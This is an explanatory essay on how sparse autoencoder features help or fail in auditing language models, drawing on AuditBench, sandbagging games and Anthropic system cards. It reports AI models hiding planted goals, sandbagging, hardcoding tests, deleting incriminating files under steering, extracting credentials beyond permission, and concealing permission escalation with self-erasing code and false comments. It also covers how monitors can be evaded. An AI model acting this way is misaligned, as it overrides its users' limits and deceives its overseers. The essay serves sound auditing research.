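Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the first two each absorb some of the third and become (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), the three pairwise cosine similarities become 0.36, 0.6 and 0.6, and their mean, c, rises from 0 to 0.52. In the synthetic data, c was lowest at the true L0. The auditor trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the point below which c rises sharply.

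For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, that point was near an L0 of 200. Classifiers built on a few features also did best near that L0 across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the paper concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The evidence comes from a few layers of two small models. For Gemma-2-2B, c also changed little over a wide range of L0, so c is more useful for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the best one.

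The best L0 probably differs between concepts, too. In *A is for Absorption*, the cleanest first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B came from SAEs with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an SAE's L0 can be too high for some of its features and too low for others. An auditor who doesn't know what concept to look for is safer searching SAEs with several values of L0 than relying on one.

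### What remains in the reconstruction error

Whatever the SAE doesn't reconstruct stays in the reconstruction error, where a search of features can't find it. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a linear formula can predict much of this error from the activation. This would be expected if the dictionary lacked some directions, because a missing concept's contribution stays in the error along its original direction.

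Shrinkage would also make the error predictable. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation would leave an error equal to 10% of the activation, without missing any concept. But O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in their medical SAEs or in Gemma Scope, so it can't explain why the medical SAEs left less of this predictable error. They take the difference as evidence that training on medical text recovered missing features. However, the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor a linear correction could explain was larger for the medical SAEs, although the paper's discussion describes it as smaller.

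An auditor can at least check the SAE's reconstruction error on the audit texts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that text unlike a model's training data, such as text with typos, activates more SAE features and often has a larger reconstruction error. An unusually large error on a group of conversations is a reason to distrust a clean result for that group. A small average error is less informative, because a concept that affects one token in 10 million barely changes the average.

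A concept can even disappear without causing any reconstruction error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which two concepts have opposite directions, as they did in one of the small networks studied by Elhage and colleagues. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only the difference, 0.2 along the first direction. The SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly by assigning 0.2 to the first concept and 0 to the second, so the second is missing from the list of active concepts.

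### Concepts spread over many features

Each SAE feature is a single direction in activation space, but some concepts occupy a larger region. For example, researchers have found that language models arrange some concepts in a circle. An SAE needs several features to cover a circle, each active on one arc. If a behaviour depends on the whole circle, its effect is split among those features, and each may rank too low for the auditor to read it.

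Such concepts also use up features that rare ones need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of features among concepts to minimise the average error. Suppose a circular concept occurs on one token in 10, and giving it an eleventh feature lowers the error by 0.001 each time. This lowers the average error by 0.0001 per token. A first feature for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens might lower the error by 1 each time, but this lowers the average by only 0.0000001. The eleventh feature for the common concept therefore reduces the average error 1,000 times as much. This account assumes that different concepts never share features, which absorption contradicts, but it explains how a very large dictionary can still lack rare concepts.

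Meaning may also depend on which features are active together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that how much the meaning changed, as people would judge it, did not match how much the set of active features changed. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that examining features one at a time could miss a concept that depends on their combination.

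### The wrong layer or the wrong token

An auditor usually searches one layer, and the relevant information may be somewhere else. After layer 17, Gemma-2-2B has already copied a word's first letter from the word's own token to the last token of the prompt, where it predicts the answer. Ablating features on the word's token then had little effect, so Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond that layer.

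The mortgage assistant might similarly detect job loss at the word "redundant" and move the information to the end of the customer's message. An auditor who ablates a feature at "redundant" in a later layer, after the information has moved, would see no change in the advice and might wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't affect it. Searching more layers and tokens reduces this risk but adds comparisons.

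### When the trigger is absent from the audit texts

These problems can occur even when the audit texts contain the behaviour. If the texts don't contain it, even a perfect dictionary may not help. Suppose the assistant recommends expensive loans only when a customer mentions a particular broker. If no audit conversation mentions the broker, the feature for that name has strength 0 on every token, so it can't rank highly by strength, frequency or the difference between two sets of conversations. If the SAE's training text didn't mention the broker either, the dictionary probably has no such feature.

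The rest of the mechanism may look normal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors in which a trigger makes a model switch to another language. The researchers, who knew the trigger, suppressed the switch by ablating selected features. Activating features associated with the trigger moved ordinary prompts into the target language, mainly for French. The paper also cites evidence from models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that such triggers use the model's existing language components rather than a separate circuit. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would find features for French and have no reason to suspect them, since the model can write French.

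An auditor could steer the model with each feature on ordinary prompts without needing the trigger, but this would show only that the model can recommend expensive loans when steered, not that any real input makes it do so. Comparing the assistant with its base model doesn't help either if both process every audit text the same way.

### How much does silence rule out?

Suppose the dictionary does have a feature for the broker's name, and it is inactive on all 3,000 prompts in the audit. If the name occurs in a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance satisfies:

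(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the feature is active on no more than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of this kind. At a bank with a million conversations a month, that limit still allows about 1,000 affected conversations a month. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million prompts.

The limit depends on how the auditor chose the prompts. If the 3,000 prompts are minor variations on 50 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 6%. The limit also applies to the feature, not the concept. If absorption or rewording leaves the feature inactive in half the cases where the concept is present, the limit for the concept doubles to about 1 in 500. Neither limit covers deliberate use by someone who learns the trigger, because past conversations don't predict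 how often that will happen.

A different calculation estimates whether the search would have found a behaviour that was there. For the auditor to notice it, the SAE must have learned a relevant feature, the ranking must put that feature on the shortlist, and the auditor must recognise its importance. For the first step, take the 43% recovery rate of the best SAE design in the more realistic synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues. Assume a 50% chance for each of the other two steps, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

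0.43 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

The audit would then miss the behaviour about 89% of the time. Suppose the auditor had thought there was a 20% chance that the assistant had a hidden behaviour, and that the search never raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is:

(0.2 × 0.89) / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

The clean result lowers the chance that the model has the behaviour by only two percentage points, from 20% to about 18%. If each step of the audit had a 90% chance of success, the audit would find the behaviour, if present, 73% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 6%.

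None of these figures was measured in a real audit. The SAE in the synthetic test recovered mostly common features, so 43% is probably too high for a rare trigger. It could be too low for a behaviour that runs through many conversations, or one that several features could reveal. The calculation also assumes that the audit texts contain the trigger. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the overall chance of success falls to about 1%. Repeating the search with new seeds helps with features that the SAE learns only in some runs, but it doesn't fill gaps in the texts, which are the same in every run.

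### What the auditor can report

An auditor who finds nothing can describe the search and what it would have caught. For the mortgage assistant, the report might read: "We sampled 3,000 conversations at random from last month and searched them with three SAEs at two layers. We read the 100 highest-ranked features from each and tested 20 by steering and ablation. None of these tests changed which loans the assistant recommended." The report should also give the SAEs' reconstruction error on these conversations and identify their training text.

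The report would be more useful if it gave a measured success rate instead of assumed ones. A colleague could add a few conversations containing a rare cue, without telling the auditor what it is, and see whether the search finds it. This tests whether the dictionary and the ranking can detect such a cue, but not whether the auditor can connect it to the model's behaviour, which would require a model with a planted behaviour. Even a high success rate would apply only to behaviours like those in the test, so the auditor still couldn't say that the assistant has no hidden behaviours.

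## How well do features help auditors find planted behaviours?

To test a whole audit, researchers plant a behaviour by training it into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count successes and compare tools.

In an auditing game, auditors try to find a behaviour planted in a model. This is harder than the atlas study's search for planted objectives, which started from prompts that brought each objective out. *AuditBench* reports that in a blind game in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it.

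A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also differ in skill, and there are too few expert auditors to repeat a game enough times for statistically meaningful results. A language model can play the same game many times, starting fresh each time, so in 2025 researchers at Anthropic built agents to do the auditing.

### Anthropic's investigator

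One of these agents, the investigator, can chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools led it to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and it then confirmed this.

Anthropic tested the investigator in the game the human teams had played. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. More attempts would explain much of this gain, because four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴).

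The researchers report that interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were key to winning the game. This is only indirect evidence for features, because the researchers credit both kinds of tool, and few outside auditors can search a model's training data. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent. They took steps to avoid overfitting, but the agent might still do worse in a new game.

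### How *AuditBench* plants and hides behaviours

A single game can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most answers, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in particular situations. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

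To plant a behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one of two kinds of text:

- Chats. The model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents. The model learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which an assistant called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4.

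Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when questioned. *AuditBench* found that, before any training against this, the chat-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on 51%. It then collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them without the admission. The weaker form of training taught the target model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger form also taught it to avoid the original confessions, which cut the confession rate to 1–2% in the first release.

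The investigator agent in this study was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. In each run, the agent submitted ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

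### What each tool added

The SAE tool takes the 50 strongest features on each token of 50 generic prompts, filters out low-level features and incoherent groups, and gives the agent the names of the rest.

The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret goal is". In one version of each tool, the agent wrote its own inputs. In the other, which the researchers call scaffolding, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and collected all the results.

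| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent's own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of target. The five white-box tools, including SAEs, did best on document-trained models with the weaker confession training, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger confession training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than chat alone.

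The best black-box tool's lead depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of runs on document-trained models, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 readily writes another one. On chat-trained models with the stronger confession training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The SAE result covers one simple way of using features. The tool takes no instructions, so an agent that suspects a bias about AI policy can't look up which features are active on a question about AI policy. The tool ranks features by raw strength, without comparing the target with the original Llama, and it doesn't let the agent steer with features or ablate them. An auditor with those options might do better, but the study didn't test this.

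### Opposition to AI regulation and hardcoded tests

The SAE tool clearly helped with one document-trained model, which had the weaker confession training. The model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with the SAE tool. The tool showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

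Other tools did better on the same model. Auditors succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

This success could also have been luck. If the SAE tool had no effect, a difference this large between two sets of 16 runs would occur less than 1% of the time for any one model, but with 56 models to choose an example from, the chance of at least one equally unlikely increase could be as high as 35%. Luck is a less likely explanation given the agent's reasoning, which followed the features to the right subject. The model was also one of the 12 that *AuditBench* used to choose the tool's coherence cutoff, so the tool may work less well on models that weren't used to design it.

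The agent failed with another model, although the features were relevant. When this model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the listed tests and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

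The difference between the cases may come from how much a feature's subject reveals about the planted behaviour. An agent that knows to ask about AI regulation will soon elicit the model's opinion of it. But if theSAE feature only points the agent to programming contests, it will see correct code until it happens to set an impossible problem and check the solution on tests that the model hasn't seen. Similarly, the bank's auditor could learn from a feature named "mortgage arrears" which customers to ask about, but not that the assistant steers them towards expensive loans.

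Neither features nor the other white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, probably because generic prompts don't mention Anthropic and so don't contain the trigger. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour was planted, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor could apply an SAE to these messages, which contain the trigger, but the study didn't test such combinations because it gave the agent only one extra tool at a time.

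### Why good evidence doesn't always help

*AuditBench* also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a judge model was told the true behaviour and decided whether each of the tool's outputs, seen one at a time, was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on such tests but didn't improve the agent's success rate. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

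Agents often don't use a tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never called it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why scaffolding helps so much, but it can't explain much of the SAE result, because a single call to the SAE tool returns all the information it can provide.

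A noisy tool can also draw the agent away from a search that would have worked. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had collected. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead. On document-trained models with the weaker confession training, the Petri summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

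Irrelevant features can also lower an auditor's success rate. Cywiński and colleagues asked a small auditor model to guess a secret word from another model's hints. It guessed correctly 42% of the time from the hints alone. When it also received features from the original model, which had no secret, its success rate fell to 19% with written descriptions of the features and 9% with lists of related words.

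The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour. The judge model could see the link between contest problems and hardcoded tests because it was given the answer, while the agent had to find that link among many possible ones. Black-box evidence has the same problem. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it directly. A developer who evaluates an SAE tool by checking whether its output fits the known answer will therefore overestimate how much the tool would help in an audit.

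### When the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for

Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor whether to guess a word, an instruction hidden in Base64 code, or the user's gender, so it didn't have to think of the behaviour from scratch. For each guess, it saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and, in some conditions, the top-ranked features, given either as written descriptions or as the words closest to each feature's direction. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, while those for the instruction are the best similarity score out of 100 across five guesses.

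| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts: exchange only | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| With feature descriptions | 62 | 20 | 85 |
| With feature words | 85 | 35 | 58 |
| Direct questions about the secret: exchange only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| With feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| With feature words | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| With a prefilled answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |

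Features helped much more here than in *AuditBench*. The auditor only had to choose between two genders, so a feature description that mentioned women's health was enough for a correct guess. In an open-ended audit, the same description would be one of hundreds, and nothing would show that it related to the secret.

The best way to present the features depended on the secret. Lists of words worked better for the secret word and the encoded instruction, while descriptions worked far better for gender. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell in advance which format will reveal it.

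Features were almost useless on direct questions about the secret word, because the model could refuse to answer without representing the word "gold". An auditor is therefore better off collecting activations while the model does something that requires the secret, such as giving a hint. Prefilling didn't reveal the word either, but it was much better than features at revealing the other two secrets.

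### Models that hide their abilities

The bank's auditor might also want to know whether a model is performing as well as it can. Concealing abilities in a test is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. The red team trained five models. Two did badly on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and their results with the password proved that they could do better. The other three were harmless, but some had distracting behaviours, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

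The auditor classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test always restored its full performance on that test. But this sometimes also improved harmless models, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

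The blue team had not used SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, which the red team had built from that model. The strongest features on the tests included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These were more common in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama, whose top features more often concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step reasoning.

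Feature 17006 is named "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In one of the sandbagging models it was more active on tests than on ordinary chats, but only the increase was unusual. For example, if the feature averaged 2 on both kinds of text in the original Llama, but 1 on chats and 2 on tests in the sandbagging model, an auditor who looked only at the tests would see no difference between the models. The real feature wasn't among the strongest on the tests and tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly. The blue team also had no access to the original Llama, so it could not have checked whether the increase was normal for a model reading test questions.

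Even the original Llama could have misled an auditor. Its strongest feature on the tests is named "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model refused none of the questions. This feature was not in the top 20 on ordinary chats, so an auditor who saw it become prominent on the tests might have concluded that an honest model was withholding its abilities. Taylor and colleagues didn't run the SAE on the three harmless models from the game, so there is no estimate of how often such mistakes would happen. They remain divided on how much SAEs would have helped the blue team.

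One suggested test is to ablate or steer the suspicious features and watch the test scores. If removing a feature for "errors" raised a model's score, the model must have been able to score higher than it did. But the training experiment suggests that harmless models might improve too. If they do, a higher score would show that the model had unused ability, but not that it was hiding it.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

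Researchers plant most of these behaviours by briefly fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, whereas real faults may emerge over long and varied training. Narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces. Cywiński and colleagues first trained their word-keeping and gender models only on examples related to the secret, with as few as 300 conversations for a word. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box tools unrealistically good at finding the word. Cywiński and colleagues then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat, and their published results come from the retrained models.

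*AuditBench* also acknowledges that fine-tuning may leave traces in a model's activations that reveal what it was trained on. It cites work in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Its own chat-trained models saw only one ordinary conversation for each demonstration of the behaviour, so they may well carry such traces. If so, planted behaviours should be easier to find with features than real ones, which makes it more worrying that SAEs helped little in *AuditBench*.

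Planted sandbagging could also be harder to detect with an SAE than sandbagging a model chose itself. The red team trained its sandbagging models directly to give worse answers, so they may do this without internally representing any deception. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might have to represent that plan, and an SAE could have features for it. Taylor and colleagues consider this plausible and offer weak evidence for it. In a practice game, white-box and prompting methods worked better on a model that had learned to sandbag by copying answers written under explicit instructions to underperform. They also note that a real sandbagging model might not think of itself as underperforming.

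The way researchers plant a behaviour affects which tools can find it. In *AuditBench*, success rates averaged 51.3% across tools on document-trained models with the weaker confession training, and 22.2% on chat-trained models with the stronger kind. Nobody knows which of these is closer to a real fault. However, a bank's assistant is more likely to learn a bad habit from answers that its trainers rewarded than from thousands of documents describing the habit, so the chat-trained models seem to be the better guide. The SAE tool's success with AI regulation came from a model trained on documents that described its views on the subject at length.

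Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended faults. In an early version of *AuditBench*, about 11% of the training examples for the stronger confession training wrongly used a user's message as the model's answer. The models learned to write the user's next message after their own, and did so in 20% of the transcripts the researchers checked. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent could have reported this fault and still failed, because it was not the planted one.

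Auditors' success also depends on whether the model conceals its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that were trained to sabotage the company but not trained to hide it. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models. This result is much better than the blue team's, but the saboteurs were easier to catch. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A method that accused harmless models 70% of the time would still clear both in 9% of such tests.

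The system in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) searches for unexpected behaviours that nobody planted, then tests explanations of them by editing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Agents with interpretability tools that read activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result is about explaining behaviours already visible in a transcript, so tools that read activations could still be useful for finding behaviours that no transcript has shown.

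## How have developers used features to audit their own models?

Developers can also search a model they intend to release, which has no planted behaviour, so nobody knows in advance what there is to find. Anthropic describes such searches in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release.

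### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As training went on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often said during safety tests that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness worried Anthropic because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave worse in real use. Ignoring the transcripts in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because it may recognise other tests without saying so.

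The researchers looked for signs of this with a form of model diffing that compares one model at two points in its training. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot (a saved copy of the model) and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked features by how much their average activation rose between the two. One set consisted of honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence.

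The researchers singled out four features, which concerned fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. On the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise in activations. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

The researchers ranked the features without labels, but used judgement to choose among them. The top ten for the honeypots included only two of the four features, along with features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in JSON, a data format. On a test about financial crimes, the feature that rose most was for sexual roleplay, and the researchers did not include it in their steering experiments. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the model may have learned to recognise that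 kind of scenario in particular.

A second method, which doesn't use an SAE, supported the finding. It exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the newer model gives a token a score of 3 and the older one gives it 1, then at α = 1 the amplified score is 5. Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and either an earlier snapshot or the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. In both cases, the amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answer.

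### What suppressing the features changed

To find out whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The researchers found some of the other six by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four directions were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

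| Test | Normal answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, strongest suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but for most directions the rate of misaligned actions rose to no more than 5%, and for some it did not change. In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to expose the assistant's own misconduct. The model normally refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one contrastive vector suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests that the unsteered model had recognised the test without saying so, but the steered model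 also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, so steering may instead have weakened its reasoning.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stricter control would have used unrelated features that had also become more active on the honeypots, such as the one for colons in JSON. The random features were also not matched to the contrastive vectors, which had different lengths.

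The feature for fake or suspicious content had one of the strongest effects in longer conversations run by an auditing agent. But it also responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fraud", and a model that is less alert to fraud might go along with it whether or not it suspects a test. Most of the new misbehaviour was of this kind, with the model complying with harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own goals. The contrastive vector for fictional and real scenarios had similar effects, and the two prompts used for it don't mention fraud or ethics, which supports Anthropic's interpretation.

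Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. It had the earlier snapshot answer each of the 100 honeypots ten times, because the final model mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness may affect how the model behaves, but these features explain little of why some answers are good and others bad.

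In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the model's awareness of being tested had some effect, but doubts that it was the main reason for the model's better safety scores. The model also improved in tests that could easily have been real situations, with nothing to show that they were tests.

### Changes to the training of Claude Opus 4.5

Partly because of these findings, Anthropic changed how it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. It removed the kinds of data and tasks that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, including everything that resembled a honeypot. This is the clearest case in which an audit with features led to a change, but the features were not the only evidence, since anyone reading the transcripts could see that Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned tests.

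The change only partly worked. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training it mentioned them about as often. Suppressing evaluation awareness now increased misbehaviour only slightly, and only in some tests. Random features also came closer to matching these effects than before. They had similar but weaker effects in the auditing agent's conversations, and sometimes equally large effects in tests of flattery and deception. Anthropic concluded that awareness influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, but acknowledged using different directions and tests for the two models.

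### An omitted search result

Features can also help explain a single strange transcript. An auditing agent gave an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 fake search results in which Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team during a scandal. The model's reply left out this news and gave the user a cheerful summary of the field from memory.

The researchers examined the transcript with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injection (planting instructions or false information in material that a model reads) was active on the search results. Before and during the answer, features for ignoring prompt injections, "holding back one's true thoughts" and fake explanations were active. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly judged the results to be fake, had left them out because it was trained to ignore such material, and had represented the omission as a kind of concealment.

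The researchers found the same pattern in other training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. They also had the model continue the original transcript as if someone were analysing it. In 12 of 30 continuations, the analysis mentioned that the answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This shows that the model can describe the omission as deceptive when analysing the transcript, but not that it did so while answering. Anthropic does not report steering with these features. It called for more research on this part of its training but announced no specific change.

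In the same audit, a feature for fraud or deception was active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic took this as a reason to be cautious about training models to play humans. But the examples that activate the feature most strongly often involve someone assuming a false identity, and roleplay also involves an assumed identity. "Fraud" may therefore be too narrow a name for the feature, and its activity may not show that the model represents roleplay as fraud.

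### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used features to search large numbers of transcripts from training:

1. Choose features. The researchers listed concerns such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for them. They added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
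2. Flag transcripts. They took each feature's maximum activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1% for a reference set.
3. Filter. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.
4. Review. People read the groups that looked most worrying.

This is largely a monitor for known concerns, although the SAE learned its features without labels. The number of flags is also a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves. If 10,000 transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 100 of them, even if the model misbehaved in none.

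The monitor found real problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active when the model searched a computer for the files used to score its work. In another, a bug in the training task had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, but rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

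Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had revealed, but it doesn't say which ones. It never used the features' activity to reward or penalise the model. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that a model penalised for using one direction can learn to store the concept somewhere else, where a monitor that reads the old direction would miss it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar when misalignment returned outside the features they had blocked.

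### Features that work in both directions

Anthropic also used features to study why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials. When the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched for credentials and then tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

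Subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" feature stopped the search for credentials, and the model continued with ordinary methods. Unexpectedly, adding it also reduced the search, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour, while adding more led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a warning against it. If the bank found a "risky advice" feature in its assistant, subtracting it might therefore remove the assistant's caution as well as the risky advice.

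This work also weakens part of the argument about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found that the feature for fake content became more active during training and that suppressing it increased misbehaviour, and inferred that the rise in activity was probably one reason the model's behaviour had improved. In Mythos Preview, the effects of individual features often changed during training, and the features with larger effects were not clearly the ones whose activity had changed most. In some cases a simple text search of the training data was more useful, because it found examples that had reinforced the bad behaviour.

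In the most serious transcripts, the model covered up what it had done. In one, an early version found a way to run code with permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. It added a comment with an innocent explanation, that erasing the code would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it worked. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, as quoted in an online copy, treats features like these as evidence that the model was aware of its deception even where its words were ambiguous.

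Here the features add information that isn't in the transcript, but they don't settle the model's motive. A feature for concealment might activate on any code that erases its own traces. Running the model on similar code that a user had openly requested would show whether the feature activates on the code or on the deception. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, its own version of an activation oracle, which described the step as cleanup "to avoid detection". The agreement is useful, but both methods use the same model's activations, and Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details.

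### Later models and other developers

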